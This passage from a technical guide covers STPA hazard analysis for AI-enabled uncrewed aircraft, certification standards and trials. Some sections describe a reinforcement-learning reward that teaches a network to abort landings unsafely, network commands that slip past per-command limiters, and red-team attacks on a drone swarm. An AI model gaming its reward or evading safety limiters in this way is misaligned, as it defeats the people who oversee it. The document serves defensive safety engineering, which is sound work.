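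### Step 4: build loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could come about, or why the system might not carry out a safe command. In older versions of STPA, analysts looked around a diagram of the control loop for possible causes, and some found this step less systematic than the previous one. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure with four classes of scenario. In the example with low fuel, they look like this:

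| Where the problem lies | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller | The fuel reading is correct, but the software commands a waveoff anyway |
| The feedback | The fuel reading is too high, so the software treats another approach as possible |
| The path of the command | The operator forces a landing, but the command does not reach the software |
| The controlled process | The aircraft receives the right commands for landing, but the engine does not deliver enough thrust |

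For each class, the analysts ask why it might happen, and they must consider causes with and without a failed part. They can ask the engineers who know the system, which in one real project took less than 15 minutes for each of the first two classes. For more rigour, they can work through a general model of a controller, checking its responsibilities, decision rules, process model, operating modes and other inputs. They also look for solutions to the broad scenario before adding detail, while the design is still easy to change. Thomas reports greater rigour and repeatability, but concedes that the extra rules take longer to teach.

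Thomas's example gives enough information for two complete scenarios.

In Scenario 1 for UCA-2, the aircraft is on approach with too little fuel for a second attempt. The software has no measurement of the wind on the landing area, because the designers considered one redundant, so it estimates the crosswind from the aircraft's sideslip at altitude. The sideslip is high, and the software calculates that the crosswind is too strong to land. Its rule for a strong crosswind is to abort at once, without waiting for another measurement lower down, and this rule takes priority over low fuel. The software commands a waveoff [UCA-2], and the aircraft climbs away without enough fuel to come back [H-1]. It crashes [L-1, L-2, L-3], although the wind on the ground was light enough for a landing.

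In Scenario 2 for UCA-5, the operator sees that fuel is low and knows that the aircraft must land this time. The operator has received a ground report that the crosswind is acceptable and a landing confirmation from the aircraft that did not take crosswind into account. The operator concludes that the aircraft will land and sees no reason to force a landing [UCA-5]. The software then aborts without warning, and by the time the operator realises, the aircraft is already climbing [H-1]. The operator may then request another landing, which the software will abort for the same reason, and lose more time before forcing one.

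The two scenarios belong together because the operator is the safeguard against the software's mistake. The missing wind measurement affects the software, and the missing warning disables the safeguard. An analysis that treated the software and the operator as independent layers of protection would overestimate both. Neither scenario requires anyone to be careless, and waiting was a sensible decision given what the operator could see.

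Scenario 1 also shows that Thomas's classes take some care to apply. The fuel reading was correct, so the problem starts in the controller class, but another input, sideslip, overrode that reading. Thomas's rule is to trace the explanation to the edge of the controller and name the input responsible. The analysts then examine, as a feedback problem, why that input was misleading. Here the sensor measured sideslip correctly, and the flaw was using the measurement to stand for something else. The wind at altitude can differ from the wind on the ground, and an aircraft that has turned its nose into a steady crosswind may show no sideslip at all.

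Neither scenario is finished until it leads to some change. Bowers and Thomas list the resulting design flaws but leave the remedies open. For the running example, the requirements and tests might be:

| Flaw | Requirement | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Sideslip stands in for crosswind on the ground | R-1: The software must use a wind measurement from the landing area that is no more than 30 seconds old | High sideslip at altitude, light wind on the ground: the aircraft must land |
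| The software aborts before it can take a lower measurement | R-2: The software must not abort for crosswind above the height at which it has to decide | Sideslip that disappears halfway down: no waveoff |
| Crosswind takes priority over low fuel | R-3: Crosswind alone must not trigger a waveoff when the fuel is too low for another approach | The same strong crosswind with fuel just above and just below the limit: a waveoff only in the first case |
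| The operator has no warning of an abort | R-4: The software must announce an abort and its reason at least 10 seconds in advance, except when a vehicle appears suddenly | Operators in a simulator with a realistic link delay: the command to force a landing must arrive before the climb begins |
| The landing confirmation ignores crosswind | R-5: The confirmation must list every condition that could still cause an abort | Crosswind close to the limit: the confirmation must show it |

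R-3 allows a landing in a crosswind that may damage the aircraft, because the alternative is to run out of fuel in the air. A person has to make and defend that choice. If a reviewer asks why the requirement exists, the developer can trace it through Scenario 1 to UCA-2, then to H-1 and the losses. If the developer later fits a larger tank, they can follow the same links in the other direction to find which constraints and tests to revisit.

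In some scenarios, a command is sent but not carried out. For example, the operator might force a landing, but the software ignores the command because it has already switched to its waveoff mode. Fixing the feedback to the operator would not prevent this. The requirement would be that a forced landing takes effect in every mode, and the test would send the command before, during and after the switch.

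### Causes that training adds

Thomas's example does not depend on how the developer created the landing software. If someone wrote the sideslip rule by hand, a reviewer could find it. The following causes extend his example to a neural network and are not part of the published analysis. They assume that the landing network also receives sideslip and other flight data, and has learned when to abort.

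The first difficulty is that the analysts cannot read a process model from the network's weights. The network may combine sideslip and other inputs without calculating a crosswind, so it may be unclear what process model, if any, led to the unsafe command. The analysts can still ask what in the training could have produced that command.

Gaps in the training data are one possible cause. Suppose all the recorded approaches come from a flat coastal site, where high sideslip at altitude nearly always came with a strong crosswind on the ground. A network could learn to abort on sideslip alone and be right almost every time, including in tests on images and flight data from the same site. At an airfield sheltered by hills, it would repeat Scenario 1. The resulting requirement is that the data include approaches with high sideslip and light wind on the ground, and that the developer report the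 error rate for these separately.

Another possible cause is the reward. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, as a program adjusts its weights to increase a numerical reward. Suppose a safe landing scores 1, an accident on landing scores −100, and a waveoff scores 0 and ends the training run. If p is the chance of an accident on landing, the average reward for landing is (1 − p) − 100p, or 1 − 101p. This is below 0 whenever p is more than about 1%, so training favours a waveoff in all those cases, regardless of how much fuel is left.

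Suppose that the chance of an accident on landing in the crosswind is 5%, but that half of all waveoffs with this little fuel would end in a crash. Landing scores an average of 1 − 101 × 0.05, or −4.05. A waveoff still scores 0 in training, although it would score about −50 if the simulation continued to the end of the flight. The network therefore learns to wave off, because the reward favours it. The developer would have to include the consequences of low fuel in the reward and give the network the fuel state as an input, because otherwise the network could not tell when fuel was low.

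A network can also receive inputs outside the range of its training data. For example, sideslip might never exceed 10 degrees in the training data, but a gust or an iced-up sensor could produce a reading of 18. The network will still give an answer, which may look no different from a reliable one. A simple check outside the network could alert the operator when an input falls outside its training range, but it would miss unusual combinations of values that are each within range.

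### Treating the component as a black box

If explaining a network's mistakes would take too long or require information that the supplier will not share, analysts can instead assume that the network could issue any of its commands at any time, for no reason. Bowers and Thomas took this approach before the US Air Force tested an aircraft flown by networks trained with reinforcement learning. They focused on the test operation and asked whether the surrounding safety mechanisms could handle whatever the networks did.

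Applied to the landing aircraft, the analysis keeps the table of unsafe control actions but skips the question of why the network would cause them. It asks what would stop the harm instead:

| Command at the wrong time | Existing protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Waveoff when the fuel is too low for another approach | The operator can force a landing | The operator has no warning and may act too late |
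| Continue approach when a vehicle is on the landing area | The operator can order a waveoff | The flight software ignores waveoffs below 10 m |
| Waveoff and continue in rapid alternation | None | The aircraft may end up too low to climb and too fast to land |

An analyst searching for plausible reasons would probably miss the third row, since no engineer would have intended such behaviour. Bowers and Thomas found a similar weakness in the Air Force aircraft. Its command limiters kept each command from the network between a minimum and a maximum, but did not take earlier commands into account. A series of commands could therefore cause a growing oscillation even though each one stayed within the limits.

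A black-box analysis does not require an understanding of the network, and its results remain valid after retraining as long as the available commands and the rest of the system stay the same. But it is pessimistic. If no practical mechanism can compensate for a missed truck in the last few metres, the analysis yields only the requirement that the network must not miss it. The developer then has to return to the data and training to make a miss unlikely. It therefore makes sense to begin with the black box, strengthen the surrounding system where possible, and then look for detailed causes of the commands that remain dangerous.

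### The SAE standard and signs of poor work

Anyone who pays for an STPA or relies on its results needs to know whether the team did it properly. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), also known as J3307, sets out the terms, steps and order of activities. It is meant for regulators and defence programme offices as well as manufacturers, and a government contract can require its use. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) explains that the standard divides each of the four steps into smaller ones and gives the objectives, general activities and required deliverables for each. The team has to document every deliverable.

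J3307 also covers the work around the analysis, including management support, the choice of participants, the facilitator's role and an STPA implementation plan. It specifies what a team must do, while its companion document J3187, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), gives advice on how to do it.

A team can use J3307 to show that it has carried out the required activities, but not that it found every hazard. The standard sets no level of safety for the aircraft and does not fill the gap left by the missing standards for machine learning. SAE International says developers may use J3307 when they address regulatory requirements, but an authority would still have to accept the analysis as part of the evidence.

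Many weaknesses are visible in the documents themselves, even to a reader who does not know the system well. In the landing analysis, they might look like this:

| What the document contains | Why it is a problem | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| "The software commands an unsafe waveoff" | The context is missing, so nobody can derive a constraint | "The software commands a waveoff when the fuel is too low for another approach" |
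| A command to force a landing, with no feedback about an approaching abort | The operator cannot know when to use it | A warning from the software to the operator, or a finding that it is missing |
| "Sideslip sensor fails" | This is a single cause, and it misses the accident in which the sensor works | A full account like Scenario 1, with sensor failure as one variation |
| A scenario about crosswind with no link to a constraint or requirement | Nobody has to act on it or test the result | Links to UCA-2, R-1 and the corresponding test |

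A reviewer can also pick a requirement at random and try to trace it back to a loss, then pick an unsafe control action and try to trace it forward to a test. If either trace is incomplete, the rest of the analysis deserves closer review.

Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a particularly bad case, a US government project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without producing the results its sponsor wanted. They turned J3307 into a worksheet of 70 items and scored the project on each from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). Fifty-seven items scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2 and none scored 3; the other two did not apply. The project team had used STPA's vocabulary but had not carried out most of its activities.

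The auditors found that the project had no experienced facilitator, no formal training in STPA and no implementation plan, and they did not blame a lack of talent. They recommend two to five days of teaching, followed by a first project with a facilitator and regular reviews, and they warn that decision-makers need the most important findings rather than a long spreadsheet. The scores are somewhat harsh, because SAE International published the standard only in March 2025 and the team could not have followed it from the beginning. Thomas also helped to develop STPA and teaches it, so he has an interest in concluding that the team was at fault rather than the method. The audit supports the claim that the team was at fault, but it cannot show that the project would have succeeded if the team had done the analysis well.

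## What trials of STPA found and how safety offices use it

The US Army's AMCOM safety office is cautious about STPA. Mutuel presents it as a supplement to existing hazard analyses that can support the evaluation of AI systems, which gives it less standing than a required analysis or an accepted means of compliance. Mutuel thinks existing analyses may not suit some AI systems because soldiers could use these systems in such flexible and uncertain ways, but says system-theoretic analyses "carve an avenue but not a complete solution".

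### What AMCOM uses STPA for

Army programmes traditionally assign hardware, software, cybersecurity, human factors and survivability (the ability to withstand attack) to separate specialists. In the landing aircraft, a security engineer might add encryption that delays the operator's waveoff, and a survivability engineer might have the radio switched off near an enemy. Both changes could meet their own requirements and still leave the operator unable to intervene. AMCOM wants STPA to cover such interactions, hazards that arise without a failure, and human errors that come from doctrine, training or culture. It also wants to start the analysis while the Army is still deciding how to use the equipment.

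AMCOM tried STPA on launched effects, small uncrewed aircraft that a larger aircraft releases in flight. The analysts found missing interfaces and produced test cases that spanned several disciplines, but Mutuel gives no numbers. The example missions paired the launched effects with a scout helicopter that the Army cancelled in February 2024, so there will be no service experience with that combination from which to judge which findings mattered.

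Mutuel compares the steps of STPA with the eight elements of the military risk process in MIL-STD-882E and lists what STPA contributes: losses and hazards in their operational context, unsafe control actions, loss scenarios, and requirements and test cases. The following table applies this to the landing aircraft. Its entries are illustrative and do not come from AMCOM.

| Element of the military process | Contribution from STPA | What the programme still needs |
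|---|---|---|
| 1. Document the system safety approach | The scope of the analysis and the people involved | The rest of the safety programme |
| 2. Identify and document hazards | H-1 to H-3 and the unsafe control actions | Other hazard analyses, such as one for toxic materials |
| 3. Assess and document risk | The possible losses and how each could come about | Probabilities for hardware and a level of rigour for software |
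| 4. Identify and document mitigation measures | Requirements such as R-1, for a recent wind measurement | A choice between the possible measures |
| 5. Reduce risk | Nothing directly | The design change itself |
| 6. Verify, validate and document the reduction | Test cases, such as high sideslip with light wind on the ground | The tests and their results |
| 7. Accept and document risk | An account of the scenarios that remain | A decision by the responsible official |
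| 8. Manage life-cycle risk | Assumptions to check in service | Reports from the units that use the aircraft |

STPA contributes most to elements 2, 4 and 6. It would show an official who has to accept the remaining risk how the aircraft could run out of fuel, but not how often that would happen.

### The FAA-sponsored evaluation

Civil aviation specialists examined STPA in more detail in a project described in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). The participants included about 20 FAA experts and others from EASA, NASA, Brazil's civil aviation authority ANAC and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

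Early participants first wrote the questions they thought an evaluation should answer. They then learned STPA and applied it, in groups and individually, to real systems that had already gone through the standard development and safety assessment. They found out what problems those systems had shown in operation only after completing this work, and could then compare their findings with those problems and with the conclusions of the standard process.

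The participants found real flaws in design, requirements, human interactions and operations that independent teams using existing methods had missed. In the final survey, they all said STPA was a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about people and automation. On every question, more than two-thirds of those who answered agreed, though participants could skip questions they felt unable to judge. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure how many flaws each person found or missed.

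The choice of systems also favoured STPA. Each system had problems that emerged in operation, so the standard process had already missed them. A comparison on such systems can show that STPA catches some problems that other methods miss. The organisers would also have needed to include systems in which the standard process had caught serious flaws, and hide those flaws from the STPA teams, to find out what STPA misses.

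One question concerned the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019 after automatic software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The organisers asked whether STPA would catch the aircraft's automation and human factors issues more reliably than current practice, and most participants thought it would. Discussion of the accidents had overrun, and some of the participants asked had missed part of it. The executive summary attributes the view to "most" participants, but the main list of findings omits the word "most".

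The participants answered with hindsight. Someone who knows that the software pushed the nose down at the wrong time can easily write the corresponding unsafe control action. Thomas and Van Houdt also mention regulators and industry groups that used STPA to identify the aircraft's weaknesses before they received the investigators' findings. This work would be better evidence, but they do not describe it in enough detail to assess.

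The document has an FAA report number, DOT/FAA/TC-24/16, but it is not FAA policy, and the organisers did not ask the agencies for official positions. Thomas co-developed STPA, and Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors. The participants' own answers reduce the authors' influence on the findings but do not remove the effects of how the authors and organisers designed the project. In three earlier internal classes, about 70 other FAA staff had given similarly favourable answers, though one was unsure how an oversight organisation would use STPA directly.

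### Comparisons with fault trees and failure mode analysis

In fault tree analysis, engineers start with an unwanted event and work down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For the landing aircraft, the event might be a waveoff with too little fuel. This leads to a crash if the software wrongly aborts the landing and the operator does not force one. If engineers gave each of these two failures a probability of 1 in 100 and treated them as independent, the combined probability would be 1 in 10,000.

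In the scenarios from the previous section, however, the operator receives no warning of the abort and so almost never acts in time, which makes the probability close to 1 in 100. An experienced engineer could represent this dependence in a fault tree, but would first have to think of it. In STPA, analysts have to ask what information the operator needs, which gives them a reason to look for it.

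Thomas and Van Houdt summarise several comparisons on real aircraft. In one, analysts applied STPA to a Rolls-Royce engine control system that had already passed the standard assessments and independent reviews and had flown for two years. They found a catastrophic scenario in which a common cause could defeat several protections. They also found 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to late design changes. Similar systems that the FAA had approved without STPA later had two incidents in which both engines shut down. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the unsafe commands in those incidents and the corrections made after the second matched those in the earlier analysis.

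This is closer to a test of prediction than the 737 MAX question, because the analysis came before the incidents. But it is a single case, and the account relies partly on an earlier presentation by Thomas. The account also does not show how many of the 30 other causes would have mattered in service.

Researchers at Beihang University judged fault trees and FMEA ineffective against the kinds of unsafe behaviour that had led to 20 serious events. Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft manufacturer, applied both STPA and standard methods to a smoke control system and identified more accidents caused by interactions between components with STPA. A team from MIT and the University of Alabama applied STPA to a rotorcraft and found hazards that the military assessment had either omitted or wrongly rated as low in severity.

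Beihang and Embraer are independent of the group that developed STPA, but Thomas and Van Houdt selected and summarised these studies, and many on their list come from the annual STPA workshops. Their summaries cover what STPA added but not what the older methods found that STPA missed. Some of the gain may also come from having another team look at the system, whatever method it uses.

Separating these effects would require two equally experienced teams with the same documents and the same amount of time, one using STPA and the other using fault trees and FMEA. An independent judge would then count the known flaws each team found and its false alarms. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) compared STPA with the US Air Force's usual planning for test safety and surveyed test professionals about its usefulness. But it was an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, who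 developed STPA, so it is not an independent check either.

### An aircraft flown by neural networks

The comparisons above mostly concern conventional systems. In July 2023, the US Air Force first flight-tested a large uncrewed aircraft, the XQ-58A, under the control of neural networks. The networks, trained in simulation through reinforcement learning, received data on the aircraft, the safety limits and other objects, and controlled the throttle, roll rate and how hard the aircraft pulled up or pushed down. Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the networks.

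Bowers and Thomas describe the safety arrangements, which had three parts:

- The aircraft kept each command within a minimum and a maximum, and disabled the network if the speed or altitude went outside set limits.
- The developers trained the networks to stay within the limits, and the network software disabled itself if they were exceeded.
- The remote pilot could disable the network at any time and had to do so if any limit was exceeded. The test team also received a briefing on possible unsafe behaviour.

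Before the flight test, the team held three STPA sessions. The first took four days and covered the aircraft alone, including training in the method. The second took five days, again with training, and added the networks. A final two-day session examined the networks in more detail. The team treated the networks as a black box and reached three main findings:

| Finding | Why it matters | Recommendation |
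|---|---|---|
| The limiters checked each command separately, without considering combinations or earlier commands | Individually acceptable commands could produce an unsafe manoeuvre | Add a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres |
| Testers could not easily change the speed and altitude limits that disabled the network | They could not test the mechanism without flying to the real limits | Make the limits adjustable and involve testers early in the design |
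| The remote pilot had no direct indication of the network's status or actions, and "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the network was in control | The pilot could be wrong about what was flying the aircraft | Show the network's status unambiguously |

The last two findings could equally apply to a conventional autopilot. The analysis does not show that the networks themselves were safe, or how likely they were to issue commands that the limiters would allow.

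Bowers and Thomas concluded that the safety arrangements were effective but imperfect. Testers could compensate for some of the gaps with extra procedures, but these tended to be heavy-handed. Other problems had only makeshift solutions because the design was already fixed, so Bowers and Thomas recommended using STPA during design. The presentation does not compare the findings with those of an ordinary safety review, so it is unclear how many of them an experienced test team would have found without STPA.

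### Language-processing systems

Analysts can also apply STPA to software that only gives advice, where the "control action" may be an answer and the loss may be a bad decision. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, had a system that searched managers' weekly reports for risks affecting several customers. One language model identified negative passages, and another compared them across customers. A person then reviewed passages that were at least 65% similar.

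In *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) identified 13 control structures in this system. They listed 69 loss scenarios for unsafe control actions and 86 others, mostly involving commands that were not carried out properly. They proposed more than 100 mitigations, such as better selection of training data, input monitoring, and peer review.

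The totals are little help in judging the quality of the analysis. Crombie and Byrne divide the 69 scenarios into groups that add up to 83, so they either counted some scenarios more than once or made a mistake. The largest group contains 39 because they wrote three scenarios for each of the 13 structures, so that part of the count follows from the template. Some of their "hazards", such as malware in an open-source model, would be causes under the rules in the previous section.

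The analysis found a problem that testing the models could miss. Managers might leave bad news out of their reports, and improving the language models would not recover it. Crombie and Byrne suggested guidance that encourages managers to report bad news.

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University studied a proposed system that would answer questions about military planning orders, which can be more than 100 pages long. The system would retrieve relevant passages, and a large language model would use them to write the answer. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) lists 17 unsafe control actions, including irrelevant passages, false answers, late answers and a lack of human oversight.

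Schulker then compared these actions with the measures that researchers use to evaluate language models. Some measures were irrelevant to the losses, and the published research did not help with measuring cyber and information security risks. A system could therefore score well on standard tests without anyone having tested whether it reveals restricted information. Schulker gives examples of constraints, such as data curation and automated testing, but does not give the total number of mitigations.

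MITRE, another non-profit organisation that works for the US government, took a more generic approach for the Pentagon's developmental testing office. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, reduced the hazards of retrieval-based language systems to six scenarios:

- A malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content.
- A user puts the system to an unauthorised use.
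- The system produces unacceptable content in response to a harmless request.
- A poor answer goes undetected.
- The user cannot correct a poor answer.
- The user relies on the system too much or too little.

For each scenario, they suggest tests suited to the testers' level of access. To check whether poor answers go undetected, testers with access only to the whole system can observe its users. Testers with more access can also measure answer correctness, check whether the retrieved passages are relevant, or use benchmarks for the underlying model. In their fictional intelligence example, the scenario of undetected poor answers was the only one to rank high for both technical risk and effect on the mission.

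Charnetzki and Pomales began with six standard scenarios because even experts found it "very difficult and time consuming" to list hazards from a blank page, and because long lists overwhelmed programme managers. However, a team could stop after these six and miss the hazards specific to its own mission. The work by the three organisations shows that STPA can produce requirements and tests for language systems, but not that users of those systems suffered fewer losses as a result.

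### How much a careful team can miss

A 2026 exercise at the Software Engineering Institute tested completeness more directly. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes two teams working on a hypothetical swarm of surveillance drones. The defenders used STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attackers, who had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version to look for ways past the defenses.

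The teams identified the same losses and most of the same hazards, but the defenders missed the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable. The attackers proposed 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21 (52%), and 10 of the 21 (48%) were at least partly successful.

These figures do not show that STPA misses half of all accidents, because the attackers were deliberately looking for gaps, the exercise involved only one pair of teams, and some outcomes would need practical testing to confirm. Walsh and colleagues also conclude that the method helped the defenders anticipate attacks and develop protections. But the result is hard to reconcile with any claim that a finished STPA lists everything that can go wrong.

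Thomas's partial reply is that one aim of the more formal procedure for building scenarios is to let reviewers check completeness and find gaps. Reviewers can use it to see that the analysts have not considered, for example, why a correct command might fail to reach the aircraft, but not to find a hazard that the analysts left out in the first step. For a critical function, it therefore seems worth adding a second team that tries to defeat the analysis.

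### The lack of probabilities

Some certification rules require numbers, which STPA does not provide. In *Implementation of STPA methodology into military jet aircraft certification process*, Pšenička, Fukalová and Lališ (2023), from a Czech aircraft manufacturer and a Czech university, compared STPA with Europe's military airworthiness criteria. They found that it fits the qualitative criteria but could not cover the whole system safety section on its own. They suggest linking selected loss scenarios to reliability block diagrams, which show which combinations of parts must work for a function to succeed.

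For example, suppose the operator's order to force a landing passes through one console and either of two radios. The console fails on 0.1% of flights and each radio on 1%, all independently. The order gets through with probability 0.999 × (1 − 0.01²), or about 0.9989, so it is lost on about 0.11% of flights where the operator sends it. This calculation is useful because engineers can estimate the failure rates of electronic parts.

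The same method does not work for the scenario in which the software mistakes high sideslip for a strong crosswind, because no part has failed. Engineers could instead estimate how often the circumstances arise. If sideslip is misleadingly high on 2% of approaches, fuel is too low for another attempt on 0.1%, and the two are independent, both would occur on 1 approach in 50,000. But strong winds during the flight could use up fuel and cause the sideslip, so the true figure might be much higher.

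Pšenička and colleagues accept that adding numbers may give questionable results for software and human factors, and recommend it mainly for mechanical and electrical parts. They also note that MIL-STD-882E treats software separately because engineers cannot determine the probability that a single software function will fail. The objection therefore also applies to other methods, at least for software. However, testers can measure a neural network's error rate, and they can use the contexts in an STPA to decide where to measure it.

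### The skill and time required

Almost every account of STPA stresses the quality of the team. AMCOM wants people from operations, sustainment, engineering and training, with different depths of expertise and a willingness to question their own assumptions. Thomas and Van Houdt add that a facilitator typically needs years of experience leading large, successful STPA projects, and that years of reading papers and attending workshops are not enough.

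STPA's dependence on the facilitator's skill makes the method difficult to judge. If supporters credit STPA when a project succeeds and blame the facilitator when it fails, no result can count against it. The audit in the previous section found genuine omissions, so blaming the facilitator was reasonable in that case. It would be fairer to define an adequate team before the project begins and then accept the result. Other methods also depend on skill, but there may be fewer experienced STPA facilitators than engineers who can draw a fault tree.

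The time and money that STPA requires are also uncertain. The XQ-58A sessions took 11 days in total, and Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five for a detailed analysis, preferably with the test team, operators and system experts together in one room. Participants in the FAA-sponsored project thought that STPA could reduce the overall cost of safety assessment, but the project did not measure this. They also suggested that a system built mostly to level C, with level A monitors and a thorough STPA evaluation, might be better than one built entirely to level A. If so, the savings could be large, but this is still a hypothesis.

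Some researchers hope to save time with language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) observes that practitioners seldom try to anticipate the hazards of machine learning products, and proposes using language models to help. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) presents software for this purpose, which its developers tested on real STPA models. Such tools could plausibly help maintain the links between hundreds of scenarios and requirements. But a team that accepted the suggested scenarios without question would lose much of the discussion that reveals mistaken assumptions.

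### Whether an authority will accept the analysis

The FAA has taught STPA in internal classes since 2017, and EASA has used it on aviation projects and in rulemaking. The Software Engineering Institute (2026) offered a webcast on STPA for AI systems in April. But Thomas and Van Houdt found that the FAA had no guidance for applicants preparing a submission based on STPA, and no sufficiently specific criteria for reviewing one or judging the analysts' qualifications.

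Applicants also have a reason not to share their results. If a company uses STPA and finds a weakness that the standard process would have missed, showing it to the regulator could delay certification and raise questions that its competitors do not face. Participants in the FAA-sponsored project recognised this problem and recommended pilot programmes, staff training and written guidance. Some wanted STPA to be optional, while others wanted to require it. As a next step, FAA staff proposed that a joint team from the agency and industry apply STPA to a real project with an expert facilitator.

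The developer of the landing aircraft can use STPA now to find design flaws and choose tests. To get credit for the analysis in certification, the developer should agree with the authority beforehand on who will facilitate it, how reviewers will judge it, and which other analyses must accompany it.

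## Setting the level of rigour for an AI function

Once analysts know how a system could cause harm, an assessor must decide how much evidence each software function needs. The landing function of the example aircraft needs far more scrutiny than the software that logs its flight hours. Most schemes sort functions into levels and require more work at higher levels, but their criteria differ. The US military considers the possible harm and how much control the software has. In civil aviation, the level depends mainly on the possible harm, and EASA adds a scale for how an AI function shares its work with people.

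### The military criticality index

For hardware, US military engineers combine the severity of a mishap with its probability to assess risk. A single software function has no useful failure history, so MIL-STD-882E uses the software's degree of control instead of probability. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes this feature as unique to the standard.

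The severity category depends on the worst of three kinds of harm:

| Severity | Harm to people | Environmental impact | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
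| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The assessor then places the function in one of five software control categories:

| Control category | Role of the software |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | It controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing else can reliably detect a problem and intervene in time |
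| 2. Semi-autonomous | It controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or it displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | It issues commands that another controller, such as a person, must complete, or it supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. In both cases, redundant and independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition |
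| 4. Influential | It gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap |
| 5. No safety impact | It has no control over safety-significant hardware and supplies no safety-significant information |

Severity and control category together give the software criticality index, from 1 (most demanding) to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
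|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a minimum set of tasks, and the programme must record a risk if it leaves them unspecified or incomplete:

| Index | Required tasks | Risk recorded if tasks are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth for safety | High |
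| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test in depth for safety | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth for safety | Medium |
| 4 | Test for safety | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the function does not affect safety | None |

The index only sets the amount of work, although it looks like a risk rating. If tasks are missing, the programme manager must either pay for them or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the responsible official can decide whether to accept the risk.

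### The landing function with and without safeguards

A landing on an occupied area could kill a driver, so the severity is catastrophic. The control category depends on whether anyone can intervene. Given the three-second delay (6 m of descent) and the 10 m limit on waveoffs, the operator can prevent a collision only if the vehicle appears while the aircraft is above 16 m. Below that height, nothing can correct the network in time, so the function belongs in category 1.

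The developer could add safeguards, or give the network a smaller role:

| Arrangement | Control category | Index if catastrophic | Index if critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network decides and nobody can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An independent laser scanner can order a waveoff in time | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The operator must approve each landing, and redundant, independent mechanisms cover every hazardous condition | 3 | 2 | 3 |
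| The network supplies background information that the operator does not need in order to avoid an accident | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The laser scanner might prevent most of the collisions the network would otherwise cause, but the index stays at 1. Requiring the operator to complete the command is not enough for category 3 either, because the redundant mechanisms must cover every hazardous condition. The scanner and the operator's approval both protect against landing on a vehicle, but neither prevents a needless waveoff when there is too little fuel for another approach. A scanner prone to false alarms would make such a waveoff more likely.

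Turning the network into an adviser does not necessarily reduce the work required. If it displays "blocked" and the operator must react at once to prevent a collision, the function is still in category 2. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, which Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) wrote for the US Navy's ordnance safety office, concludes that category 3 is the best a function can reach if it controls safety-significant hardware or supplies safety-critical information. If the possible harm is catastrophic, such a function needs at least the work required at index 2.

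The developer could instead reduce the severity. Suppose the aircraft costs $600,000, flies only over an unoccupied, fenced site, and could not cause serious environmental damage. The worst outcome is then marginal, and the index is 3 even if the network has complete control. Restricting where the aircraft flies would reduce the required work more than the laser scanner did, provided that the fence keeps people out.

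### Design assurance levels and the safety continuum

Civil aviation's design assurance levels depend on the worst effect of a malfunction. On large passenger aircraft, level A corresponds to a catastrophic effect, B to hazardous, C to major, D to minor and E to no safety effect. Engineers account for safeguards in the assessment itself rather than on a separate scale for control, and ARP4754 can allow a lower level for an item if another, independent item protects against its errors.

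The level also depends on the type of aircraft and who is exposed to the risk. If the landing network flew an airliner and could land it on an occupied runway, its function would probably be at level A. For small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate even for systems that could lead to a loss of control. Under the safety continuum, the same network could need very different amounts of evidence on these two aircraft.

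The FAA advises applicants to begin with functions whose failure would have only a minor effect, and to move to more critical ones as experience grows. It regards experimental aircraft and small drones as good places to start. It also wants to keep the burden proportionate to the risk, because excessive requirements at the lower levels would prevent companies from gaining the experience that authorities need to set requirements for the higher levels.

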